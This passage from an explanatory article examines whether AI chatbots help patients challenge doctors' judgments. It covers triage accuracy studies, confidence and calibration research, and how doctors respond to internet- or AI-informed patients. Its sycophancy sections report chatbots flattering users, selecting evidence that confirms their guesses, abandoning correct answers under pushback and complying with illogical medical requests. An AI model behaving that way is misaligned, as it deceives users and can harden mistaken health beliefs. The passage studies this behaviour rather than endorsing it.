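The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases. These cases covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In one asthma response, the chatbot mentioned a sign that the patient was not breathing out enough carbon dioxide, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate check, it made no such mistakes in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions.

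OpenAI told Riddle that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, because Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot pick one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. But they had already argued that real users leave out symptoms and would therefore probably get worse advice than in the test.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's objection. They ran the original 60 cases, without the 16 variations, through six newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. The table compares three ways of presenting the cases.

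| How the researchers presented each case | Advice in the acceptable range, all 60 cases | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer in free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Message in a patient's style, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The models appeared to handle emergencies worse when they could answer freely, as they do in real life. But every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, and the original scale had no category between the emergency department and 24 to 48 hours. Many free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared, which a one-letter score cannot capture.

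The format could also make models look worse than they were. In an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, three of the models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. When they had to answer by letter, the same models chose the emergency option 0, 4 and 6 times out of 25.

OpenAI is therefore right that the format matters, and 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the format doesn't explain all the failures, because models under-triaged some emergencies however the researchers asked. Newer models still do. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested responses to questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

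None of these triage tests involved laypeople, so they measure the advice, not how people would act on it. A frightened patient might go to the emergency department even if the chatbot said care could wait until tomorrow, and a reluctant one might stay home despite being told to go.

### What changes when a doctor has already given an opinion

People in these experiments started with their own guess or no opinion, and none had a professional's judgment to contest. Some SymptomAI users had already seen a professional, but the researchers used their diagnoses to grade the chatbot's answers and did not ask anyone to dispute them.

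A tool that improves on a layperson's guess can still make a doctor's diagnosis worse. In Levine and Mehrotra's study, after searching, people who started with a wrong diagnosis switched to the right one 19% of the time, and people who started with the right diagnosis switched away from it 11% of the time. Searching helped overall because about half of them started out wrong.

The doctors in the study were right in 957 of every 1,000 cases. If people treated a doctor's diagnosis the way those participants treated their own first guesses, searching would correct about 8 of the 43 wrong diagnoses and replace about 103 of the right ones with wrong ones, leaving 862 correct. At these rates, searching does more good than harm only if the first opinion is wrong more than 36% of the time.

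Real patients would probably give up a doctor's diagnosis less readily than their own guess, which would reduce both the damage and the number of errors they caught. But patients who turn to a chatbot because they already distrust their doctor may be much quicker to switch.

A doctor's opinion could also change the chatbot's advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in borderline cases, the share of ChatGPT Health's recommendations that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the case mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms. Most shifts were toward less urgent care, although nearly all stayed within the acceptable range. A doctor's reassurance might have the same effect, and the chatbot would then be least likely to object when a doctor had wrongly reassured the patient.

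Researchers could test this with the cases they already have. They would show each participant a doctor's diagnosis, which would be correct in some cases and wrong in others. Half the participants could consult a chatbot before deciding whether to accept the diagnosis. Counting the justified and mistaken challenges in each group would show whether the chatbot helped people find the doctor's errors or merely made them object more often.

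## Whether people's confidence follows their accuracy

A chatbot that led a patient to more mistaken objections than justified ones could still help her if she felt surer of the justified ones and dropped the rest. Her average confidence matters less here than her ability to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, which researchers call discrimination.

Suppose a patient is right in 60 of 100 opinions about her own case and says she is 60% sure of each one. She is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use her confidence to tell which 40 opinions to drop. Another patient is also right 60 times, but she is 95% sure whenever she is right and 75% sure whenever she is wrong. She is overconfident by 27 points on average, yet she could avoid every mistake by dropping any opinion she is less than 90% sure of.

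A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect discrimination scores 1, and confidence unrelated to accuracy scores 0.5.

### How well confidence predicts accuracy without AI

Laypeople's confidence is a weak guide to their accuracy even when they use no tools. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022), in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, reanalyzed data from 91 Americans without medical training. Each had read 45 short cases, decided whether the patient needed emergency care, ordinary care or only self-care, and said how certain they were.

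| How certain people were | Judgments | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Very uncertain | 58 | 41% |
| Rather uncertain | 656 | 54% |
| Rather certain | 2,031 | 56% |
| Very certain | 1,350 | 72% |

People were right more often when they were surer, but they were rather or very certain about 83% of all their judgments and 79% of the wrong ones. The counts give a discrimination score of about 0.58. As Kopka and colleagues point out, people who seek advice only when they feel unsure will miss most of the cases where they need it.

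### What searching does to confidence

Searching the internet can make people more confident in both their right and wrong answers. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* reports an experiment in which people answered health questions before and after searching. They were confident or very confident in 61.6% of their right answers before searching and 95.5% afterwards. For wrong answers, the share rose from 55.3% to 82.0%.

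Searching increased the number of right answers, with 161 changing from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong. People were about 6 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones before searching, and about 13 points more confident afterward. Feeling unsure was therefore a better sign of a wrong answer after searching than before, but few people still felt unsure. Levine and Mehrotra, by contrast, found that their participants' confidence did not change after searching.

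Searching may also make people think they know more in general. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, ran nine experiments and concluded that people who look up explanations online mistake access to information for their own understanding. Those who had searched expected to give better explanations even on unrelated subjects. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how long people spent and what they read. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations.

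Checking a claim online can also make people more likely to believe it when it is false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on people who searched online to check whether news stories were true. In one experiment with 3,006 participants, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. This is a relative increase, so if 30 of every 100 people believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching.

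The effect occurred mainly among people whose searches returned lower-quality information. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, while the results for true stories from mainstream sources were inconsistent. People apparently came to trust low-quality outlets more whether or not the story was true, which is the opposite of what a fact check should do.

These experiments were about news, and searching does not always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching, although they had not found them very credible before. *Consulting Dr. Google* describes two experiments in which people looked up mental disorders. They learned something new about social phobia but not about depression or anorexia, and searching did not make them feel readier to make a health decision in either experiment.

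### Solving problems with ChatGPT

The best-known experiments on AI and self-assessment used logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require no legal knowledge. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 problems and required them to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each. On average, participants answered 13.0 problems correctly but thought they had answered 16.5 correctly.

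An earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 without AI, and a statistical model suggested that the ChatGPT users overestimated themselves about twice as much as that sample did. This looks like strong evidence that AI inflates confidence more than it improves performance.

The second experiment does not support that conclusion. Fernandes and colleagues recruited a new comparison group that did not use AI and promised everyone extra money for estimating their score accurately. The table shows the results for the 245 people who used ChatGPT and the 207 who did not.

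| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in right answers, out of 100 | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers, out of 100 | 83 | 73 |
| Discrimination score | 0.62 | 0.61 |

With ChatGPT, people's scores and their estimates of those scores rose by about the same amount, so they were no more overconfident than people who didn't use it. They were also no better or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore misleading, since people overestimated themselves just as much without AI.

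Still, ChatGPT users were about 10 points more confident in their mistakes, though they made fewer of them. If the same happens with medical questions, patients who use AI will raise fewer mistaken objections with their doctors but will be harder to talk out of them.

Aalto University reports that most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and often pasted in the problem and accepted the solution with little checking. In the first experiment, 59% described relying on ChatGPT in roughly this way. People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more.

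GPT-4o on its own got about 68% of these problems right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a newer model answered every question on an official LSAT correctly. Someone who copied that model's answers and guessed that 17 of 20 were right would be underconfident. So how much people overestimate themselves with AI depends heavily on how good the AI is, and a result from 2024 can't show how much they do so with today's models. But AI still sometimes gets treatment decisions wrong, so patients need to be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

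### Choosing advice and receiving it

People who choose to ask for advice may differ from those who don't, which makes it hard to tell what effect the advice has. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch addressed this in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) with two experiments on planning events such as a camping trip. They took the advice from GPT-4 and secretly removed an important step from each plan.

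In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to get the AI's advice, and they asked for it on 81% of events. Their plans covered 55% of the steps in a model answer when they took the advice, compared with 27% when they declined it. More confident planners produced slightly less complete plans when they had advice. They seemed to produce more complete plans without it, though that trend could have been chance. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that having the AI's answer makes it harder for people to judge their own performance.

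The second experiment casts doubt on this. The researchers randomly assigned 300 people to plan two events with advice or alone. More confident people wrote more complete plans, and advice made no detectable difference to that link. The weaker link in the first experiment may therefore have come from the kind of people who ask for advice, or from how people use advice they asked for.

In both experiments, people with advice were also less likely to supply what the researchers had removed. In the second, they included 18% of the three steps missing from each plan, compared with 25% for people who planned alone. A complete-looking answer seems to discourage people from thinking about what it leaves out. A patient who forgets to mention her heart failure may be especially unlikely to notice that the chatbot's advice doesn't account for it.

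### Judging a chatbot's answers

Patients also have to judge how far to trust the chatbot. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 participants could do this. Some saw difficult multiple-choice questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

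The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probability a model gave to its chosen answer. Chatbots don't normally show users this number. It had a discrimination score of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers of the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right much more often than they were. (The researchers had deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models' accuracy was lower than usual.)

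In a second round, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and the degree of certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers did respond sensibly to wording. They trusted answers with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least.

The researchers estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence by analyzing only the cases where it did. Readers' estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Chatbots could therefore help users considerably by showing how uncertain their answers are. Rick Bisaccia, a 70-year-old Californian who has found ChatGPT useful, said in Khaleej Times that it is addictive because "it presents itself as being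 so sure of itself."

However, better wording did not help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell when to be suspicious but not which answer was right. A patient who doubts the model's answer therefore has good reason to ask the doctor about it rather than replace it with her own guess.

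An AI's confidence may also influence the user's. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. After using a very confident AI, people remained highly confident even once they stopped using it. Koch also cites evidence that explanations can improve people's self-assessment if they show where the person's reasoning differs from the AI's.

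### What weak discrimination means for a challenge

Studies of people judging medical cases, solving logic problems and rating a chatbot's answers have repeatedly found discrimination scores of around 0.6. Such a score would help little in the invented example of 1,000 professional judgments, where overruling the professional could improve the results if the client dropped two thirds of her 135 mistaken challenges and kept all 60 justified ones.

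With a discrimination score of 0.6, she can't be that selective. If her confidence in each kind of challenge follows a bell curve, a cutoff strict enough to remove two thirds of the mistaken challenges also removes more than half of the justified ones. She keeps about 28 justified challenges and 45 mistaken ones. If she overrules the professional on all of them, she ends up with at most 883 right decisions, fewer than the 900 she would get by never objecting. To reach 900 at that cutoff, she would need a score of about 0.78, which is as good as the best internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured.

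Nobody has measured this score for patients' objections to their own doctors. It could be higher when a patient relies on something she knows directly, such as her own BRCA1 result, or lower if the chatbot she consults tends to support whatever she already suspects.

### How a suspicion becomes a conviction

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when that makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a patient using only true facts if it chooses the ones that fit her guess.

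Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. They start with a person who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She has several hypotheses, and her belief in a hypothesis *h* after seeing pieces of evidence *d*₁ to *d*ₙ is proportional to

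P(*h*) × P(*d*₁ | *h*) × P(*d*₂ | *h*) × … × P(*d*ₙ | *h*).

Here P(*h*) is her initial belief in *h*, and P(*d*₁ | *h*) is the chance of seeing the first piece of evidence if *h* is true. If the evidence is a fair sample of the world, she gradually comes to favor the hypothesis that predicts it best, and if one of her hypotheses is true, she becomes almost certain of it.

But suppose she tells a chatbot her guess, and it picks evidence that would be typical if the guess were true. She doesn't realize this, and updates her beliefs as though the evidence were a fair sample.

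For example, a patient thinks there is a 30% chance that a drug is causing her abnormal blood test result. If it is, 80% of the relevant facts will point to the drug, and if it is not, only 20% will. Each fact that points to the drug therefore multiplies the odds that the drug is the cause by four, and each fact that points away from it divides those odds by four.

Suppose the drug is harmless. A fair sample of five facts will typically contain one that points to the drug and four that point away, which lowers her estimate from 30% to less than 1%. If a chatbot picks facts to suit her suspicion, typically four will point to the drug and one will point away, which raises her estimate from 30% to about 96%. Her calculation is correct, and every fact may be true. Her only mistake was to assume that the chatbot would have shown her the same facts if she had suspected something else.

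If the drug were to blame, the sycophantic chatbot would give her the same mix of facts and she would still end up 96% sure. Her certainty is therefore not evidence about whether the drug is to blame. Goldman's rule about agreement leads to the same conclusion, since a source that supports wrong guesses as readily as right ones provides no evidence.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations bring a group no closer to the truth on average. They assume that people state each guess in proportion to how likely they think it is. So if 100 patients each think there is a 30% chance that a drug is to blame, 30 tell the chatbot they suspect the drug and 70 name something else. After one fact each, 38 patients have seen one that points to the drug, and their belief that it is to blame rises to 63%. The other 62 have seen one that points away from it, and their belief falls to about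 10%. The average across all 100 patients is still 30%.

In general, if *h*\* is the guess a person states, the average belief in *h* after one piece of evidence is

Σ over *d* of [P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / P(*d*)] × [Σ over *h*\* of P(*d* | *h*\*) P(*h*\*)].

The first bracket is Bayes' rule. The second is the chance that the chatbot produces *d*, which equals P(*d*) and cancels the denominator in the first. Summing the remaining P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) over all possible evidence gives P(*h*), the belief people started with.

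Real chatbots are less extreme. They sometimes disagree with the user, and what they say depends partly on what is true. A patient can therefore learn something from a somewhat sycophantic chatbot, but less than she thinks.

### A test with number sequences

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a game with GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and saw another sequence that fit the rule.

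The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. A disconfirming one might show 2, 8, 14, which fits only the true rule. A third version used random even numbers, and the default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
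|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot rarely found the rule, yet they became more confident. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. People given random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they appropriately became much less confident.

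More people dropped out of the random version than the others, which may have made its results look better than they were. Even if every dropout had failed, about a quarter of the people in that version would have found the rule. A bigger limitation is that the game suits the theory unusually well. The true rule is broader than most people's guesses, so confirming examples are easy to find and prove little. The game also took most people only about five minutes, and nothing was at stake. And the default chatbot may have treated the task as illustrating the player's guess, which is different from a tendency to please.

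A fifth version had instructions to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but none about which sequences to show. Of those who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so they did no worse than users of the default chatbot. That suggests the choice of evidence matters more than the flattery.

### Politics, personal disputes and medicine

Research on political opinions supports this. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four AI models. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People's views changed because of the one-sided facts the chatbots presented, while validation explained how much they enjoyed the conversation. Removing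 a chatbot's compliments could therefore leave most of its effect on people's views in place.

Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If patients react the same way, they may trust a chatbot least when it defends their doctor. But political questions often have no agreed right answer, so these experiments can't show whether people's confidence diverged from their accuracy.

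*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied personal disputes. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. When the forum's consensus was against the poster, AI still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

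In three experiments with 2,405 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still trusted the sycophantic AI more and preferred it. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which the paper's 2025 preprint suggests is one possible reason people were less willing to make amends.

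That danger is also plausible in a dispute with a doctor. But a diagnosis, unlike a judgment about who behaved badly in a quarrel with a friend, can be checked against a scan or a later test. Patients may also care more about being right about their health than about winning.

The evidence closest to medicine concerns what chatbots say, not how patients respond. An October 2025 study by researchers at Harvard Medical School, described in Khaleej Times, found that chatbots generally went along with medically illogical requests, such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol" (the two are the same drug). According to Danielle Bitterman, a co-author, chatbots routinely answered such requests inaccurately even when they had been trained on accurate information. Batista and Griffiths cite another study, of medical and mathematical questions, in which models switched from a right answer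 to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

GPT-5.1 is the newest model in any of these sycophancy experiments, and today's chatbots may be less agreeable. Companies have reasons to make chatbots less agreeable, but they also have a reason not to, because Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer chatbots that agree with them.

A patient can roughly test whether a chatbot is just agreeing with her. In one conversation, she says she thinks a drug is causing her abnormal results. In a separate one, she gives the same facts but says she thinks it isn't. If the chatbot agrees both times, she has learned nothing about the drug and should take the question to her doctor with no more confidence than she had before.

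## How professionals react when a client brings an AI's opinion

When a patient takes a chatbot's objection to her doctor, the decision improves only if the doctor accepts justified challenges and resists mistaken ones. In the first version of the invented example, the AI prompted 60 justified challenges and 135 mistaken ones. Patients would benefit overall from raising these challenges only if doctors were more than 2.25 times as likely to accept a justified one as a mistaken one.

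Doctors could err by taking offense and dismissing good objections along with bad ones, or by giving in too easily. Researchers were studying both problems more than 20 years ago, when patients brought printouts from the internet and asked for drugs they had seen on television.

### Printouts from the internet

*The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care* (Murray, Lo and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of 1,050 American doctors, 85% of whom had seen a patient bring in information from the internet. The researchers asked about half of the doctors to describe the last time this happened, and 430 did so.

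Most of these doctors thought the information had done no harm. Thirty-eight percent said it had improved their relationship with the patient, 54% that it had made no difference, and 8% that it had made the relationship worse. Ninety percent believed the patient wanted their opinion on the information, and about three quarters considered the information at least somewhat accurate.

But 17% felt that the patient was challenging their authority, and they described much worse visits.

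| What the doctor reported | Felt challenged | Did not feel challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship got worse | 35% | 3% |
| Visit was less time-efficient | 71% | 32% |
| Quality of care got worse | 17% | 3% |
| Patient's health outcome got worse | 13% | 2% |
| Did not do what the patient wanted | 34% | 15% |

Feeling challenged was the strongest predictor of a worse relationship. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of damage were about 15 times as high when the doctor felt challenged (odds ratio 14.9, 95% confidence interval 5.5 to 40.5). The estimate is rough because few relationships got worse. The same doctor reported both the challenge and the damage, and a visit that went badly for another reason may have left the doctor feeling challenged.

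It is unclear whether feeling challenged makes doctors more likely to refuse a patient's request. Doctors who felt challenged refused about twice as often as those who did not, but this may be because of what their patients asked for. In the adjusted analysis, only three things predicted refusal: the doctor thought the request was inappropriate, thought the information was inaccurate, or was a medical specialist. This is reassuring if doctors judge requests fairly, but a doctor who feels challenged may be quicker to find a request inappropriate.

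Murray and colleagues were more worried about doctors giving in. When doctors thought a request was inappropriate for the patient's health, they met it fully in 4% of cases and partly in 59%. Doctors had some reason to give in, since they reported a worse relationship in 27% of visits where they refused a request, 6% of visits where they partly met it, and none where they met it fully.

However, the 59% is hard to interpret. Nearly all the patients wanted the doctor's opinion, so a doctor who discussed the printout and refused the drug might have described that as partly doing what the patient wanted. The survey also relied on doctors to say which requests were inappropriate, so it can't show what happens when a patient is right and the doctor thinks she is wrong.

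### Actors who asked for antidepressants

Researchers can avoid that problem by writing the cases themselves. For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 primary care doctors in California and New York. The doctors had agreed to see actors at some point, but they suspected a patient was an actor in only 13% of visits.

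In half the visits, the actor played a woman with major depression whose symptoms had been getting worse for a month. In the other half, she played a woman with adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event. This woman had accepted a layoff, felt tired and had trouble falling asleep several nights a week. An antidepressant was clearly appropriate for the first woman and of doubtful value for the second.

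The actors also varied what they asked for. Some only described their symptoms. Others mentioned a television program about depression and wondered whether "a medicine might help". A third group mentioned an advertisement for Paxil, an antidepressant, and asked about that drug. The table shows how often doctors prescribed an antidepressant.

| What the actor asked for | Major depression | Adjustment disorder |
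|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| A medicine, without naming one | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil | 53% | 55% |

Requests therefore led to both more needed treatment and more doubtful treatment. For depression, the researchers defined minimally acceptable care as an antidepressant, a mental health referral or a follow-up visit within two weeks. Doctors offered this to 56% of depressed patients who asked for nothing, compared with 98% of those who asked about medicine in general and 90% of those who asked about Paxil.

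Doctors judged the general request better than the request for Paxil. Assuming a request never talks a doctor out of prescribing, the general request changed the minds of about 65% of the doctors who would otherwise not have prescribed for depression and 32% of those who would not have prescribed for adjustment disorder, so doctors were about twice as likely to accept it when it was justified. The request for Paxil changed the minds of 32% for depression and 50% for adjustment disorder, so naming the drug worked better for the patients who needed it less.

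These figures are rough, with only about 50 visits in each group, but they fit the view that an open question works better than a specific demand. They also fall short of the 2.25 ratio in the invented example, and the Paxil request falls far short. That ratio assumes that doctors are wrong only 10% of the time, though. If they are wrong 40% of the time, justified challenges outnumber mistaken ones by 240 to 90, and even the Paxil request would do more good than harm. The trial's doctors overlooked the needs of so many depressed patients that 40% is probably closer to the truth, at least for depression.

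The actors spoke up before the doctor had reached a conclusion, so they weren't disputing anything. A doctor who has already told a patient that she is not depressed may be harder to persuade.

### Why some doctors judged requests better

The requests seem to have changed what doctors thought as well as what they prescribed. NIMH's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* reports that doctors were more likely to consider and record a mental health diagnosis when the actor asked for medication. The rate rose from 65% to 88% for depression and from 18% to 50% for adjustment disorder. Doctors might have looked for a diagnosis to justify the prescription, but the request might also have drawn their attention to a problem they would have missed.

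The actors also complained of wrist or back pain. Requests for an antidepressant did not appear to distract doctors from that pain, according to UCSF's *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (2006).

How the doctor listened mattered a good deal. In *Exploring and Validating Patient Concerns* (2007), Epstein, Shields and colleagues had coders score recordings of the visits. Doctors scored higher if they expressed sympathy or followed up on what the patient said, and lower if they changed the subject. When a patient complained of back pain, one low-scoring doctor asked what the patient did for a living. The table compares antidepressant prescribing in the lowest-scoring third of visits with the rest.

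| | Depression, no request | Depression, request | Adjustment disorder, no request | Adjustment disorder, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring third | 5.8% | 57.9% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Other two thirds | 35.7% | 60.0% | 10.5% | 30.8% |

When doctors explored little, they prescribed mostly to patients who asked, and the diagnosis made no significant difference. When they explored more, the diagnosis mattered about as much as the request, and they were far more likely to treat depressed patients who did not ask.

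The number of questions these doctors asked about depression did not explain their better results. But Epstein and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to listen well, and good listeners may be better doctors in other ways. The groups were also small.

The doctors in this trial refused 36% of requests from actors portraying depression and 53% of requests from those portraying adjustment disorder, according to NEJM Clinician. In a later analysis described by I.M. Matters (2010), satisfaction stayed high when the doctor refused while taking the patient's perspective into account. However, the actors knew the study's design and did not have depression themselves.

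*Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* similarly recommends that doctors acknowledge the initiative of patients who bring information from AI, listen respectfully, and then check whether the information is accurate and relevant. The antidepressant trial suggests that this approach could help doctors tell good requests from bad ones.

### What held up in later research

Later surveys mostly support Murray and colleagues' finding that doctors don't mind informed patients. Lu and Schulz (2024), in *Physician Perspectives on Internet-Informed Patients*, reviewed 22 studies and found that most doctors had neutral or mixed views. In surveys from the United States (Murray and colleagues' own), South Korea and the Netherlands, around 20% felt that such patients challenged or undermined their authority. The balance of opinion varied, though, and in the Korean survey more doctors thought that discussing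 internet information harmed the relationship (25.6%) than thought it helped (16.6%).

Lu and Schulz describe two kinds of response, participative and defensive. Participative doctors go through the information a patient brings, explain their reasoning and admit what they don't know. One Israeli cardiologist looks up unfamiliar things that patients mention and sometimes adopts them. Defensive doctors refuse to discuss the information or dismiss the internet as a source. A 63-year-old Swiss gynecologist tells patients to forget what they read and listen to him.

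Many doctors react differently depending on the patient. Canadian and Norwegian doctors welcomed patients who had read up on a condition but disliked dealing with those who had already diagnosed or treated themselves. Swiss doctors became defensive when patients seemed unwilling to consider their advice. They were also more cautious when a patient seemed to understand little about health, which they judged partly from education. Education may be a reasonable guide, on average, to the quality of a patient's information, but doctors who rely on it could fail to listen to a less educated patient who is right.

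Patients give similar accounts. In *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Tan and Goonawardene (2017) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that searching for health information online could improve patients' relationship with their doctor, depending on whether they discussed what they found and how well they already got on. In one survey, 49% of patients who thought the doctor felt threatened by their information were seriously dissatisfied with the consultation.

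Neither review shows how often doctors changed a wrong decision because of what a patient had found. The studies mostly measured what people thought of the encounter, and people can be satisfied with an encounter even when a mistake goes uncorrected.

### Doctors whose patients use AI

Doctors' early reports about AI resemble their reports about the internet. For *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, Almalki and AlMubarak (2026) surveyed 393 doctors in Saudi Arabia in January and February. Two thirds had met patients who used AI for health information. Of all the doctors surveyed, 40.5% thought patients' use of AI had a positive effect on the doctor-patient relationship, close to the 38% who said this about internet information in Murray and colleagues' survey, though the questions differed. Most (78.4%) saw risks in self-diagnosis. Most of those who had met patients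 who used AI said that consultations took longer and that these patients challenged their decision-making. The researchers recruited doctors through social media, which may have attracted those with strong opinions.

American patients report few hostile reactions. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026), 58.2% of 524 adults said their doctor had reacted collaboratively when they discussed AI information about symptoms. Another 24.4% described the reaction as neutral, 5.7% as dismissive and 2.7% as defensive. But the question was worded as if everyone had had such a conversation, and all 524 people answered it. Since only about a third of American adults use AI for health, some respondents were probably imagining how their doctor would react.

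*Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a small survey of people affected by rare diseases, reports less positive results. Of 115 respondents, 90 had never discussed AI information with a health professional. Among the 23 who had and described the reaction, 14 found the professional supportive and nine found them skeptical. The skeptical professionals may have been right to doubt what the AI said.

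### Advisers who feel insulted

The strongest evidence that professionals resent AI comes from outside medicine. In *Offended by the algorithm*, Spassova and Palmeira (2026) studied how advisers react when a client also consults AI. They ran four experiments with roughly 180 to 300 people each, according to Setionago (2026) in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*. In all four, participants were less motivated to work with a client who had consulted AI than with one who had consulted another human adviser. They also tended to see the AI user as less competent and less warm. The reaction persisted even when the client had used AI only for background information.

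The researchers argue that advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves, so they feel insulted when a client treats the two as comparable. Advisers seem to be insulted by the comparison with AI rather than by the second opinion. *Consulting multiple advisors*, an earlier paper by Palmeira and Spassova, argued that advisers generally don't mind clients consulting other people, at least under some conditions.

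Spassova and Palmeira ran four experiments, the first with people who had experience advising others and the other three with ordinary adults who imagined working in roles such as travel planning, finance and nutrition. They did not test doctors, although the headline of Udinmwen's *It feels like a slap in the face* was a warning never to fact-check your doctor with ChatGPT.

At least one scenario also involved more than a second opinion. Monash University's *Revealed* describes how participants imagined spending an hour helping a client plan a trip, only for the client to book it through another travel agent, either human or AI. Months later, the client came back for help with a new trip. That travel agent has lost a sale, whereas doctors whose patients ask ChatGPT about a prescription have usually lost nothing, although they may still feel slighted.

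The experiments measured how willing advisers were to work with the client, not whether they would correct a mistake the AI had found. An offended adviser might put less effort into reviewing the case, or might review it more carefully to prove the AI wrong. Nobody seems to have tested which is more common.

### When an AI contradicts the clinician

Doctors may also react to the harm a disagreement could do to their standing with patients. Two experiments have examined how patients see a clinician whom an AI contradicts, though in both the AI's opinion came through the clinic rather than from the patient.

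In *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 American adults had an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex concluded that cognitive behavioral therapy would suit them, then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed.

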